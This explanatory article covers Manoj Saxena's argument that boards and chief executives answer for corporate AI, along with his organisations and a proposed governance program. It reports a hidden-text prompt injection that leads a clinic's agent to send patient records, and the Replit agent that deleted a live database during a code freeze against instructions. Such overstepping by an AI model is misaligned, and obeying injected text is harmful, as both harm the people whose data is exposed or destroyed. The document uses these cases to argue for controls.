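# Manoj Saxena on corporate boards and executive accountability for AI governance

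## Saxena's career and the organisations he speaks for

Manoj Saxena is a software entrepreneur in Austin, Texas. He was the first general manager of IBM Watson, the business IBM built around the question-answering computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He now leads Trustwise, a company that sells software for controlling AI systems, and the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that companies join for guidance on governing their AI and for an outside assessment of how well they do it. He argues that a company's board of directors and chief executive must answer for what its AI does.

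### Boards, chief executives and technical teams

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board oversees management on their behalf. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the broad strategy and asks whether the company is managing its serious risks. Most directors have other jobs. They meet several times a year and depend heavily on what managers tell them. The chief executive runs the business day to day, divides the budget and decides what each manager is responsible for. Technical teams choose, build, test and maintain the systems.

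If a bank wants software to handle refunds, its engineers can measure how often the software makes mistakes and cap the amount it pays out. But the chief executive has to decide whether customers should have to accept that error rate and which executive is accountable when money goes to the wrong person. The board has to check that someone has made these decisions. AI governance means the policies, roles, checks and records through which an organisation decides how to use AI and who answers for it.

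If the refund software can make the payment itself, it is an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as making payments or changing records, as well as producing text. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to act on it before much happens, but an agent can act without waiting for a person. Saxena gave an example to the business podcast Inspired Insider. A patient emails a clinic with an ordinary question and adds, in white text the doctor cannot see, a request for the records of everyone who visited that week. The clinic's agent reads the whole message, treats the hidden line as an instruction and sends the records. Saxena calls this a "silent breach" because the system seems to an onlooker to be doing its job. Part of the fault is technical, since the agent cannot tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. But someone also made a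 management decision to give the agent access to every patient's records and permission to send them outside the clinic.

### From software founder to Watson

Saxena earned management degrees from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India and Michigan State University, according to London Tech Week's *Manoj Saxena*, a speaker's biography. He then founded and ran two venture-backed software companies. Commerce One bought one in 2001 and IBM bought the other in 2006, according to MultimodalAI's *Manoj Saxena*. He holds 34 software patents, which London Tech Week describes as AI patents. But in Brave's *AI That Acts*, a podcast interview from late 2025, he said that his earlier patents dealt with publishing web pages, personalising websites and building service-oriented applications.

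Saxena ran IBM's Watson software division from 2011 to 2014. In January 2014 IBM put $1 billion into a new Watson Business Group, which he helped to form. He left IBM that year to start a venture capital fund for AI. He also became executive chairman of CognitiveScale, an Austin company that made AI software for businesses, in 2014, according to Champions Speakers' *Manoj Saxena*.

His board experience comes partly from public service. He chaired the board of the San Antonio branch of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank, and retired after six years. Brave's biography calls him chairman of the Dallas bank itself, which is a larger post. MultimodalAI also lists past board seats at CognitiveScale, the AI company SparkCognition, several charities and the London Stock Exchange, though Champions Speakers describes him as an adviser to the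 exchange's board. If he was an adviser there, his known seats were mostly at young technology companies and non-profits, while much of his advice goes to large banking and health care companies, whose boards face heavier regulation.

Saxena also lectures on designing ethical AI systems at the University of Texas at Austin and contributes to a University of Cambridge program on responsible leadership. He told Inspired Insider that he was teaching when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that he returned to business because of the rush to build ever larger models with little thought for controlling them.

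### What he took from Watson

Saxena said in the Brave interview that the first lesson of those years was that people will not adopt a technology unless they can trust its output or get an explanation of its decisions. A quiz machine only has to be right, but a cancer patient and the doctor who must sign the prescription both want to know why the system recommended one combination of medicines over another. Trust and explanation can exist without each other, though Saxena treats them as nearly the same thing. Doctors rely on laboratory tests that have a good record but whose workings they could not describe, and a wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation. The company Saxena now runs works mainly on trust, through tests, limits and records of what a system did.

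His second lesson is that AI succeeds when a company applies it deeply in one domain and puts disciplined processes around it. He is sceptical that a single general intelligence can be equally good at every subject. General-purpose models have since become capable in many fields at once, which weakens his view as a forecast about the technology. It is more useful as advice about putting AI to work, because a hospital, for example, still has to fit a general model to its own records, rules and staff. Trustwise follows the lesson in this narrower sense, because its software works with any model but its safeguards vary with the task.

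He also concluded, and tells boards, that a company should treat AI as a lasting capability, like electricity or email, and decide what business result it wants before turning to data and models.

Saxena was recalling all of this more than a decade later, and he offered no figures or case histories. Watson's record was also uneven. Rajeev Ronanki, a health-technology executive who was then at the consultancy Deloitte, appeared with Saxena on a panel in PwC's *How do you govern AI globally?* (2026). Ronanki credited him with bringing AI into large companies, and added that some of it worked and some did not. Saxena's lessons deserve weight as the informed testimony of a practitioner who saw the difficulties up close.

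### The Responsible AI Institute

The Responsible AI Institute is a charity under US tax law that describes itself as independent. Individuals join for free, and companies pay according to their tier. In return, according to the Institute's *Membership*, companies get working groups, executive roundtables, model policies and research, and can have the Institute assess their AI governance. At the highest tier, it also licenses parts of TrustX, its framework for AI agents, to firms that use it in work for their own clients. The Institute's earlier description of the tiers included the right to display its logo in marketing. Organisations that meet its criteria receive a badge. The Institute says the badge is not a certification and that it does not audit legal compliance.

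The Institute's members have included the chipmaker AMD, the consultancies KPMG and Boston Consulting Group, the oil company Chevron and the payments company Mastercard. Its total membership is unclear. It currently claims 3,200 members in one place and a "community" of more than 44,000 in another, and neither figure is a count of paying companies.

Accounts of when the Responsible AI Institute was founded differ as well. The Institute gives 2016 on its website and in its *Frequently asked questions*, as does AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). But the Institute gave 2017 when it announced Seth Dobrin's appointment as president, and Champions Speakers gives the same year. In *From Policy to Practice*, a short 2025 essay, Saxena wrote that he had founded it eight years earlier. On the panel that PwC published, also in 2025, he said nine years and added that he was running Watson at the time. Running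 Watson at the time fits neither 2016 nor 2017, since he left IBM in 2014.

The dates make more sense as stages. Angela Shah's *Austin Innovators Form Group to Promote Ethical Use of AI Tools* reported the launch of AI Austin, with Saxena among its leaders. By June 2018 a non-profit named AI Global (2018) was announcing its first large project, with several of the same people behind it. The legal entity dates from 2019. When AI Global later changed its name, the Responsible AI Institute's *What's in a Name?* counted five years of work up to that point. Most likely, an informal effort began in 2016 and the present charity was created in 2019. The year 2017 probably reflects a different view of when the effort became an organisation.

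The Institute's announcement about Dobrin named five organisations as founders: the University of Texas at Austin, the insurers USAA and Anthem, CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation. Saxena chaired CognitiveScale, and the Saxena Foundation is his family's. Shah's *Austin Group Joins Other Tech Efforts to Promote Responsible AI Use* reported that AI Global's 2018 project, an online marketplace for AI components, ran on a software interface that CognitiveScale had developed. Saxena was therefore pairing a non-profit with a company of his own in the same field several years before he started Trustwise.

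Most of the Institute's money comes from its members. Siviq, a database of charity filings, reproduces the Institute's tax return for the fiscal year 2024, which shows revenue of $1,743,850. Membership dues supplied $1,548,984 of that, or 89 per cent. Service contracts brought in $112,042, and other gifts $81,549. The Institute also lists partnerships with AI vendors and support from private foundations among its sources of funding. The foundation grants on record are small. Cause IQ's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute* lists $90,000 from the Ayco Charitable Foundation and $10,958 from the Saxena Foundation. The Institute tells companies that it has no commercial stake in their AI systems, and nothing in the return contradicts this, but it depends on fees from the same organisations whose governance it offers to assess.

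The return also shows who controls the Institute. The board had six voting members, four of whom the Institute counted as independent. Saxena was president and a director, and was paid $58,765. The secretary also worked as an executive assistant for him and for several other organisations he owns. Member companies cannot elect the board or approve its decisions, so the Institute's description of its assurance work as "member-led" can only refer to how members contribute to that work. These are the Institute's own figures, and no outside accountant audited its financial statements.

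### Trustwise

Saxena is founder and chief executive of Trustwise, and founder and executive chairman of the Institute. He started Trustwise around the time of ChatGPT's release and looked first to banks for customers. Its first product, Optimize:ai, launched with $4 million of seed funding. According to theCUBE Research's *Trustwise's Optimize:ai Launches, All Eyes on Gen AI Safety and Efficiency*, the software checked text from AI models for invented facts, leaks of sensitive data and breaches of company policy, and helped customers cut computing costs and carbon emissions. A later product, Harmony AI, deals with AI agents. BriefGlance's *Trustwise Taps Veteran Exec to Lead Charge in AI Trust Management* puts the company's total funding at $16.1 million, including $12.1 million from a later round. BriefGlance is not a strong source, but the remaining $4 million matches the seed funding.

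Saxena explained to Inspired Insider how the service works. The software first classifies a customer's AI system by how much risk it carries and how independently it acts, which he compares to asking whether the customer is building a golf cart or a tank. It then recommends safeguards from a library of more than 1,100 policies and controls, which draw on published standards, including those of the US standards agency NIST and the European Union's AI Act. Next, it simulates the system at work to test the safeguards before the customer puts it into use. Once the system is running, the software checks actions before the agent carries them out. On the PwC panel, Saxena described the service as a human resources system for agents, then wondered whether "prison systems" might be more accurate.

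Like Trustwise, the Institute classifies agents by risk, and its catalogue of more than 1,700 controls refers to several of the same standards. The Institute assesses companies, while Trustwise sells the means of enforcement, so a company could in principle buy Trustwise's product to do well in the Institute's assessment. Saxena therefore earns money from the need he describes, which is a reason to check his claims but does not prove them wrong.

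### Where his views are found

Saxena has said little about boards, and his remarks are spread across interviews, conference panels and short texts. The podcast interviews are the most direct source. He talks at length and without a script, although the hosts rarely challenge him and the transcripts garble some of his words (Brave's gets his surname wrong). Panels need more care because he often moderates them. On the panel PwC published, he opened with his own view of agents and then mostly asked questions. Jenn Kosar, who runs PwC's AI assurance business, was the one who argued for voluntary checks by an outside firm. For some events there is only a program entry, such as AI Data Analytics Network's *Manoj Saxena*, which gives the subject of a September 2025 panel but not what he said.

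The article by theCUBE Research mostly paraphrases Saxena, so its comparison of the Institute to J.D. Power, which rates cars for consumers, may not be in his exact words. Product announcements quote him directly, but a press office may well have drafted the quotations. In Help Net Security's *Trustwise secures AI deployments from security risks*, he says that agents need oversight just as human employees do, and in June 2026 the Responsible AI Institute quoted him on why banks need new ways of approving autonomous AI.

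Two 2025 documents, both titled *From Policy to Practice*, show how easily Saxena's views can be confused with those of his organisations. Saxena signed one, the essay that dates the founding to eight years earlier. The other is a Responsible AI Institute press release about its change of strategy that year, and the executive quoted in it is Jeff Easley, then the general manager. Saxena presumably agreed with the release, but its wording belongs to the Institute. His essay also praises a research paper by other people, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, as a "foundational roadmap". This ties him to the paper's general direction, but it would be a mistake to quote its individual claims as his.

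## Why he holds boards and chief executives responsible for AI

Saxena's reasons for holding boards and chief executives responsible for AI come mostly from two unscripted conversations in 2025, his interview with Brave and a panel that PwC published. In them he made three separate points that together support this view, though he did not join them into one argument. The first is that AI is a business capability, so a company cannot leave it to its technologists. The second is that an AI agent is an actor, so someone has to supervise it much as they would an employee. The third is that governments are not making rules fast enough, so companies must regulate themselves more.

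The first two points show only that managers must take charge of AI, and a company could meet that requirement by giving the job to the head of each business unit. The chief executive is needed because someone has to settle conflicts between those units and divide the money among them. Saxena says little about why the board should be involved, beyond expecting managers to report to it. The best reason for involving the board is a legal duty that he did not mention in either conversation.

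### AI as a business capability

Saxena told Brave that he speaks to many boards and tells them AI is "too important to be left to the technologist". As with the bank's refund software, engineers can measure the errors but have no authority to decide how many of them customers should accept. They will probably not explain that decision to a regulator either.

Josh Geltzer, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, compared AI with cybersecurity on the firm's podcast episode *AI In the Public Interest*. About fifteen years ago, he said, boards could regard cybersecurity as a technical matter for specialists, until some damaging incidents changed their minds.

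Many directors cannot judge the technical answers they get. Business Chief (2026) cites research by the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that 83 per cent of boards in the S&P 500 index of large US companies had named AI a material risk, but only 2.7 per cent of the directors on those boards had disclosed any expertise in it. Some directors may know more than they disclose, but the gap is very wide. On the WilmerHale podcast, Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, cited a survey she credited to McKinsey, in which 66 per cent of boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. If a board asks whether the company's refund agent is accurate and hears that it makes one mistake in a hundred, that number means little unless a director thinks to ask whether the test cases resembled real customers.

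Saxena's advice to start from the business result partly answers the objection that directors lack technical knowledge, because they can judge that result, and its effect on people, without knowing how a model works. Directors who are not accountants can oversee a company's accounts because outside auditors check them against settled standards. But Jenn Kosar of PwC told Saxena's panel that traditional audits, which review past events, will not work for AI agents, and that the newer methods are not yet fit for purpose. Boards can therefore decide what AI is for and how much risk to accept, but they need technical advice from someone who does not report to the team that built the system.

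### The second workforce

"AI is not an app. AI is an actor," Saxena told Brave. An application waits for an instruction, while an agent can plan a task and work on it for hours. He therefore describes agents as a "second workforce" of digital employees and says companies should vet and monitor them much as they do new staff. A manager might soon have ten people and a hundred agents, he said, and would report to the board on the performance of both. One large conglomerate told him it expected to have 100,000 agents within a year.

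He predicted that organisation charts would start to show agents in 2026. Large companies have adopted more of them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said that theirs was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures do not show whether anyone manages agents as staff.

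Comparing an AI agent to an employee gives a board familiar questions to ask, such as who took the agent on, what it may do and who supervises it. The comparison fails when something goes wrong. Employees can lose their jobs, pay damages or go to prison, and knowing this affects how they behave, but an agent has no job or money to lose. A company that blames an agent for a wrong payment has not named anyone who can answer for it, and talk of digital colleagues makes that excuse easier to offer.

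Naming the agent's manager solves only part of the problem. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* reports that AI tools and agents are concentrating accountability in fewer employees. The manager Saxena describes, with a hundred agents, would answer for far more decisions than one person could check. If that manager had no say in how many agents to take on, whoever decided shares the responsibility.

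Others have questioned the comparison for different reasons. Deloitte, quoted by StarCIO, warns that companies risk giving agents work better left to humans if they take the comparison too literally and hold agents to standards designed for people. *What Business Leaders Should Know About AI*, from Columbia's Data Science Institute, raises the broader question of whether methods for governing humans make sense for AI at all.

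Saxena is not consistent about it. In the Brave interview he also called AI "nothing but a tool" that does what people have told it to do, and on the panel he doubted that agents would act like proper employees. He exaggerated when he told Brave that an AI is a different thing every hour. Jessica Lewis, a WilmerHale litigator, was more careful on her firm's podcast, saying that AI systems can change after launch as models update, so a board cannot rely on a single review.

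Saxena could reply that an agent is an actor because it chooses its next step without waiting for a person, but also a tool because people remain responsible for the result. He did not put it this way, though Natasha Allen, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, came close on his panel. She said that courts have been treating agents somewhat like employees or contractors, as extensions of the organisation, so liability can come back to the organisation. An injured customer then knows whom to sue, but the company still has to settle which person inside it should answer for the decision. Vogel advises boards to ask which senior executive is ultimately accountable, because a company that has not decided this is putting itself at risk.

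### What Gartner predicted

Saxena also warns that badly controlled agents are an insider threat. He told Brave that, according to the research firm Gartner, 80 per cent of AI "risks and disasters" by the end of the following year would come from the internal misalignment of AI rather than external security threats.

Gartner's prediction was narrower. The firm expected that, through 2026, breaches of companies' own policies would cause at least 80 per cent of unauthorised AI transactions, and malicious attacks would cause the rest. These breaches would involve oversharing of information, unacceptable use or "misguided AI behavior". Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* reproduces the prediction from a February 2025 Gartner report.

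Only the last of these involves an AI system going wrong. An employee who pastes a client list into a public chatbot breaks company policy even if the chatbot works correctly. The figure is also a forecast of the share of transactions, which doesn't measure severity, since one attack could do more damage than a thousand careless uploads. Silverfort's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* quotes a later version in which Gartner kept the 80 per cent but applied it to AI agent transactions through 2028.

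Saxena's paraphrase therefore overstates the evidence that AI itself will misbehave. The original wording better supports his argument about management, because managers are responsible for deciding what employees may share and making sure they comply.

### Slow laws and self-regulation

On the PwC panel, Allen said that the law moves slowly. She said the federal government had turned from safety towards innovation and that there was a patchwork of state laws, none of which gave companies a clear answer about agents. Saxena replied that regulation was "one piece" but that companies needed to regulate themselves more. He compared AI with cars, saying that hundreds of thousands of people died over several decades before manufacturers built in seat belts, airbags and crash zones. With agents, he said, there may be only three to five years to do the equivalent.

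Allen pointed out that relying on companies is a weak approach because, without an incentive or requirement to act, everyone has to be altruistic. Saxena added, in support, that the two main drivers of technological progress had been "enforcements or disasters", and that enforcement was receding. If he is right, most companies will improve only after a disaster. Eva Nahari, a chief product officer on the panel, doubted that every driver would have fitted a seat belt if it had only been recommended, and wanted developers to build the controls in. When an audience member objected that the panel was assuming corporations would behave well, Saxena passed the question to Allen, who answered that companies, states and regulators should all act without waiting for one another.

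Kosar gave the best defence of self-regulation. In her experience, large companies in the same industry agree on minimum standards out of self-interest when a failure would hurt them all, as a wave of security breaches would hurt every bank. But she said that smaller companies and start-ups often lack the money or the motive, and she wanted government to protect interests such as the safety of children. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, also looks to governments to settle questions that affect all of society. Boards are badly placed to settle them because shareholders elect boards, and most of the people a company's AI might harm have no vote.

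On The McKinsey Podcast, Rich Isenberg said that safeguards for AI agents fail when employees can choose whether to use them, because anyone can go around them. He also found the most specific regulations the most helpful, and gave the European Union's AI Act as an example. A company that faced no penalty for ignoring an industry standard could go around it much as those employees go around safeguards.

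Saxena still sees a role for government. At the end of the panel he asked it to define good practice, work more closely with industry and, as the biggest buyer, open its purchasing to start-ups. If government bought only from companies that met its standard, they would have a commercial reason to comply, though he did not make that connection. Trustwise, a start-up that sells AI controls, could gain from such changes in purchasing. Fortune (2024) published a commentary with the more sweeping view that boards should become "guardians of AI" if governments and non-profits do not take on the job.

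Saxena would do better to make the narrower claim that a company deploying an agent will bear many of the losses when the agent fails, and so has reason to control it whether or not competitors control theirs. That incentive does not protect outsiders from harm that causes the company no loss, but it is enough to justify a board's attention.

Saxena was vague about liability, which determines how much of a loss a company bears. When an audience member asked whether companies would be held responsible for AI, he compared it to chemicals, which are in toothpaste, house paint and the coating on a nuclear facility and need different rules in each. He did not say who should pay when an agent causes harm. Kosar said that companies and the people involved are already responsible under existing rules, but that few understand what they are getting from each supplier of models, data and computing.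 Allen advised reading the contracts, because they divide the risk between a company and its vendors. A board could approve an agent without realising that the company had agreed to bear the vendor's share of the loss.

### The duty of oversight

Directors also have a legal reason to pay attention. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery described the duty of oversight in the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors and officers must have a system for detecting serious risks and must act on its warnings. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they can be liable either for putting no reporting system or controls in place or for consciously failing to monitor a system they had.

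In both cases, shareholders who sue must show bad faith, meaning a sustained or systematic failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of red flags. An honest mistake is not enough, even if it was costly. Delaware companies can protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that a director with that protection can still face an oversight claim. This is because courts treat bad faith as a breach of loyalty rather than carelessness.

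Shareholders rarely win oversight claims against directors. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, who called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Two suits against Boeing's directors show that the outcome can depend on whether the board had a committee responsible for safety. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) recounts the first, which followed the two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's board had no such committee until after the crashes. The court let the claims proceed in 2021, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The board had its safety committee by January 2024, when a panel blew out of another Boeing jet in midair. Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed their claims in August 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses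 Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) concludes that the law requires directors to make a good-faith effort but doesn't require them to be infallible.

The court looks harder at risks central to the business. Blue Bell Creameries' board had no system for monitoring food safety when the company's ice cream caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Delaware's Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors in 2019, as Sonnenfeld and Tian also recount. Current and former Blue Bell directors testified at trial in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first *Caremark* trial, and Bloomberg Law expected the directors to win. Chief executives can face these claims as well. In January 2026, the Court of Chancery allowed a claim over sexual misconduct to proceed against a company's directors and chief executive, as Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling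 Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reported.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. Lewis said the same on the WilmerHale podcast that July. She expects judges to apply the ordinary test and ask whether the AI affects something "mission critical". AI in a regulated company's main product, used directly by customers, could well meet that test, but a chatbot that finds personnel forms for employees probably would not. She also warned that shareholders' lawyers often use a board committee's written charter as the standard the company should have met, so directors who promise close supervision of AI and do not provide it may create evidence against themselves.

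The duty therefore partly supports Saxena's position. Where AI is central to the business, directors who have no way of learning about its failures take a legal risk. But the duty does not require them to govern AI well, and a board that sets up a reasonable system and pays attention to it will usually avoid liability even if the AI does serious damage.

### Who oversees AI governance now

Most companies have not put either the chief executive or the board in charge of AI governance. McKinsey's *The state of AI* reports a survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries, conducted in July 2024. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28 per cent said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17 per cent said the board was. The share naming the chief executive was smaller at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which are more like the banks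 and health care companies that Saxena advises.

The two shares can overlap, because respondents named two leaders on average. They also reflect what employees at various levels believed, and employees may not see a board as in charge of AI even if it reviews AI along with other risks. McKinsey's account of its 2026 survey gives no updated figure for either share, so it is unclear whether more chief executives and boards have taken responsibility as AI agents have spread.

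## The governance program he asks companies to build

Saxena asks companies to build a responsible AI program, a standing arrangement of staff, policy, risk review and training. The company writes a policy, lists its AI systems, rates each one for risk and autonomy, and chooses controls to match. It tests each system in simulation before launch, then monitors it and keeps records. Saxena himself described the later steps to Brave and Inspired Insider. The model policy comes from the Responsible AI Institute, and the fullest list of executive duties comes from a handbook that he endorsed but did not write.

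### The company policy

An AI policy sets out which uses of AI a company allows, what checks a new system needs and who can approve it. The Responsible AI Institute (2024) launched a policy template on 6 June 2024 that companies in any industry can adapt. It covers a company's AI principles and objectives, data management, risk management and procurement. *AI Policy Template*, the institute's early description of the document, also mentions project management and rules for accountability and oversight.

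The template draws on two standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and reviews a company uses to run its AI and improve how it does so, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The Institute says only that the two standards informed its template, so adopting the template does not show that a company meets either one.

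The Responsible AI Institute publishes the first page of its AI policy template openly and sends the rest to people who fill in a form, according to its *Use Our AI Policy Template to Get Started Fast*. Its public descriptions of the template do not list duties for particular executives. In Nordot's *Responsible AI Institute offers new AI policy template*, Hadassah Drukarch, then the Institute's director of policy and delivery, recommended that companies think about the role of executive leadership. She said the lead could be the chief information officer, the chief technology officer or a chief AI officer, depending on the company. Two of those three run technology departments, which fits badly with Saxena's view that AI is too important to leave to technologists. The Australian government's *AI policy guide and template* (2026) is firmer, with a named senior owner and approval by the chief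 executive or the board.

### What the Handbook asks of executives

Genpact, a technology services company, published the *Responsible AI Handbook* in 2025 with a chapter from the Institute. The handbook says senior executives should allocate resources, set clear policies and hold people accountable for how they use AI. It also suggests an ethics board, regular audits and a way for employees and customers to raise concerns. Genpact recommends a working group of business, technology, privacy, legal and compliance staff, and an AI governance officer to coordinate the work.

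When someone proposes a new system, executives should ask four questions:

- How was this AI trained?
- What biases might it have?
- How will we explain its decisions to customers or regulators?
- What is the plan if something goes wrong?

In his endorsement, Saxena calls responsible AI the infrastructure for innovation, so he supports the general approach, but the list is Genpact's. Genpact sells AI services, and the Handbook includes tips for talking about responsible AI in client meetings.

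The four questions suit a system that gives advice better than one that acts. A company that buys a model may never learn much about its training, and none of the questions covers what the system can do. The Responsible AI Institute later filled that gap for banks by suggesting that they ask which systems an agent can reach, what data it can see, whether anyone can reverse its actions, who is accountable, and what evidence shows that the agent stays within approved limits. An executive who can ask only one of these questions should probably ask whether the action is reversible, because that determines how much harm a mistake will do.

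### The inventory and the risk level

An AI risk inventory is a register of the AI systems a company uses, listing each one's owner, purpose and risk level. Saxena told Inspired Insider that "you can't control something unless you classify it", and a company can only classify the systems it knows about. Some come inside software the company buys. In June 2026, the Responsible AI Institute (2026) warned that companies often deploy AI agents this way without clearly understanding what the agents can access or decide.

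Saxena wants companies to classify AI by what it does. He told leaders to look at a system's actions and ignore its name, in a webinar summarised in Simpplr's *How to govern AI in the new agentic age*. Two suppliers may each sell an "assistant", but if one drafts letters and the other sends money, they need very different safeguards. The Institute's risk model scores a system on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority, the systems it can reach and the data it can see, and turns the scores into a risk tier. Any combined score can understate one severe danger when the others are mild. A bank could guard against this by placing every agent that can move money in a high tier, whatever its other scores.

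### Controls, trials and records

Trustwise's routine is to classify a system, choose safeguards and simulate it, which Saxena sums up as "assess, control, and optimize". The safeguards, or governance controls, are measures such as a permission limit, a human approval step or a log. One system might need seven controls from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and three from NIST. Optimising also means cutting waste. Saxena told Brave that efficiency is a safety requirement, because an agent stuck in a loop can use up a large computing budget.

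He also wants each agent to have something like an employee's file. A unique identity lets the company see which agent took an action and switch off only that agent. Permissions limit which systems the agent can use and what it can do in them. A scorecard compares its performance with targets, and an audit trail records its actions. Before launch, the agent should complete a 90-day probation in simulation.

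A simulation can run thousands of cases without hurting anyone, but it contains only the situations its designers thought of. Human employees serve probation on real work. A careful company would therefore follow the simulation with a period in which the agent proposes actions and a person approves them. It would also repeat the trials whenever the supplier changes the model.

After launch, the company watches for drift, a gradual change in how the system behaves. Saxena expects "guardian agents", a term he takes from Gartner, to supervise the agents that do the work. A manager with a hundred agents will need that kind of help. But a guardian agent can make mistakes too, and one built on the same model as the agent it supervises may miss the same problems. Each guardian agent needs its own entry in the inventory and its own human owner.

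Saxena doesn't specify who is accountable for each step. Banks already divide such work among three groups: the business unit that takes a risk, a risk department that challenges it, and internal auditors who check both. AIUC, an insurer of AI systems, proposed a similar division in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Under its proposal, the owner of a deployment would make the case for deploying it, and people outside development and operations would challenge the risk level, controls and test plan. A company could apply that division to Saxena's program.

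| Step | What the company should have | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Written rules on use and approval | Chief executive, with the board's approval |
| Inventory | A complete register of AI systems | Business owner for each entry, AI governance officer for the whole |
| Risk level | A tier, with reasons | Business owner, after a challenge from the risk department |
| Controls | Limits that work in the live system | Business owner, with the technical team that builds them |
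| Simulated trials | Results judged against limits set beforehand | The executive who approves the launch |
| Monitoring and records | Logs, a scorecard and incident reports | Business owner, with checks by internal audit |

### An illustration: a bank's payment agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent to refund fees that it charged customers by mistake. The bank and all the figures here are invented.

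The inventory entry lists the agent's purpose, its supplier, its owner (the head of customer service), and its ability to read customer accounts and send payments. The bank puts the agent in the high-risk tier because it moves money without waiting for a person, and the bank may not recover a wrong payment. The agent gets its own login and a limit of $200 per refund, which it cannot change. Larger refunds go to an employee.

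The head of retail banking decides before the trials that at most 0.5 per cent of refunds may be wrong. The technical team then runs the agent on 20,000 past cases with the payment system disconnected. It gets 60 wrong, or 0.3 per cent, which is within the limit. But in 12 of those 60 cases it would have paid the wrong customer, so the executive refuses to launch until the payment system itself blocks any refund to an account other than the one that paid the fee.

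In its first three months of live work, the agent makes 10,000 refunds a month and gets 20 wrong in the first month, 30 in the second and 70 in the third. The error rate for the quarter is 0.4 per cent, so a board that saw only the average would think all was well. A useful report gives the monthly figures and shows that the third month broke the limit. It also records that errors rose after the supplier updated the model, and that the owner has brought back human approval until the team repeats the trials. It then sets out a decision for the board, such as whether the bank should keep using a supplier that changes its model without notice. The report also serves as a warning to directors, who have a legal duty to act on warnings of serious risk.

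### The Replit case

Saxena told Inspired Insider that in July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, which sells software that lets people build applications by instructing such an agent, deleted a live database. The database held more than 2,500 records on executives and companies. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the agent ignored an instruction to stop making changes. Saxena offered this as an example of a "silent breach", although a missing database is easy to notice. He did not explain what access the agent had or who had granted it, so his short account gives little basis for judging how the deletion could have been prevented.

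A policy would probably not have helped, since the freeze was a rule and the agent broke it. An inventory entry would not have stopped the deletion, but it might have led someone to ask why a coding agent could change live data. Classifying the agent by what it could do would have put it in a high tier, because deleting data can be irreversible.

The controls are the most likely to have worked. However the agent interpreted its instructions, it could not have deleted the live database if it had been able to change only a test copy, if the system had blocked all changes during the freeze, or if a person had been required to approve any deletion. Simulated trials might have revealed that the agent sometimes ignored a freeze, if the testers included one and the fault was common enough to appear. Monitoring would have helped least, because a deletion can finish before anyone reads an alert. Good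 records would still have made the cause easier to find.

Software engineers used separate test databases and restricted permissions long before AI agents existed. The case therefore supports Saxena's demand for permissions more than it supports the need for a new kind of product. His program would still have been useful if it had required a named person to check that these protections were in place.

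### Maturity stages and the move from policy to tools

The Institute uses a maturity model, a scale of stages by which an organisation judges how developed its AI governance is. Its chapter in the Handbook describes five:

1. **Aware:** a few people raise concerns, but nobody has organised a response.
2. **Active:** some policies and tools exist, but departments work separately and it is unclear who is in charge.
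3. **Operational:** teams share goals and repeatable processes, and someone owns the work.
4. **Systemic:** AI governance is part of purchasing, design reviews and business strategy.
5. **Transformative:** the company also helps others, for example by contributing to standards.

The Institute puts most organisations between the second and third stages. The third matters most for Saxena's argument because it is the stage at which a named person becomes responsible. The fifth measures a company's influence on others, so a company could reach it while its own controls were still weak. The Institute has also used other scales. Its RAISE Pathways program, launched in February 2025, sorted companies into four tiers, from Explorer to Transformer (Responsible AI Institute, 2025). A director who hears that the company has reached "level four" should ask which scale that refers to.

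Later that month the Institute announced in a press release that it was moving beyond policy advocacy to practical tools. It said the main reasons were that companies were adopting agents quickly and that governments were retreating from regulation, as when the United States revoked its executive order on AI and the European Union withdrew a proposed law on AI liability. The Institute planned six products that it called AI agents, including an assistant for writing policies, a monitor named Watchtower that would look for risks in real time, and access to research reports.

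Saxena explained the change in his own essay, writing that agents create problems that traditional frameworks "simply cannot address" and that there is almost no room for error when agents can carry out financial transactions without human oversight. The change also brought the Institute closer to Trustwise's business.

### Badges and TrustX

The Institute's verification badges are meant to show outsiders that a company does what its policy promises. In April 2025, the Responsible AI Institute (2025) opened a trial version with separate badges for machine learning, generative AI and AI agents. Reviewers look at the system and the organisation, and the badges cover security, cost and sustainability, governance, and effects on workers and vulnerable groups. The Institute based the badges on more than 1,100 controls. Saxena gives the same figure for Trustwise's library, which may be a coincidence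 or mean the two organisations use a common catalogue.

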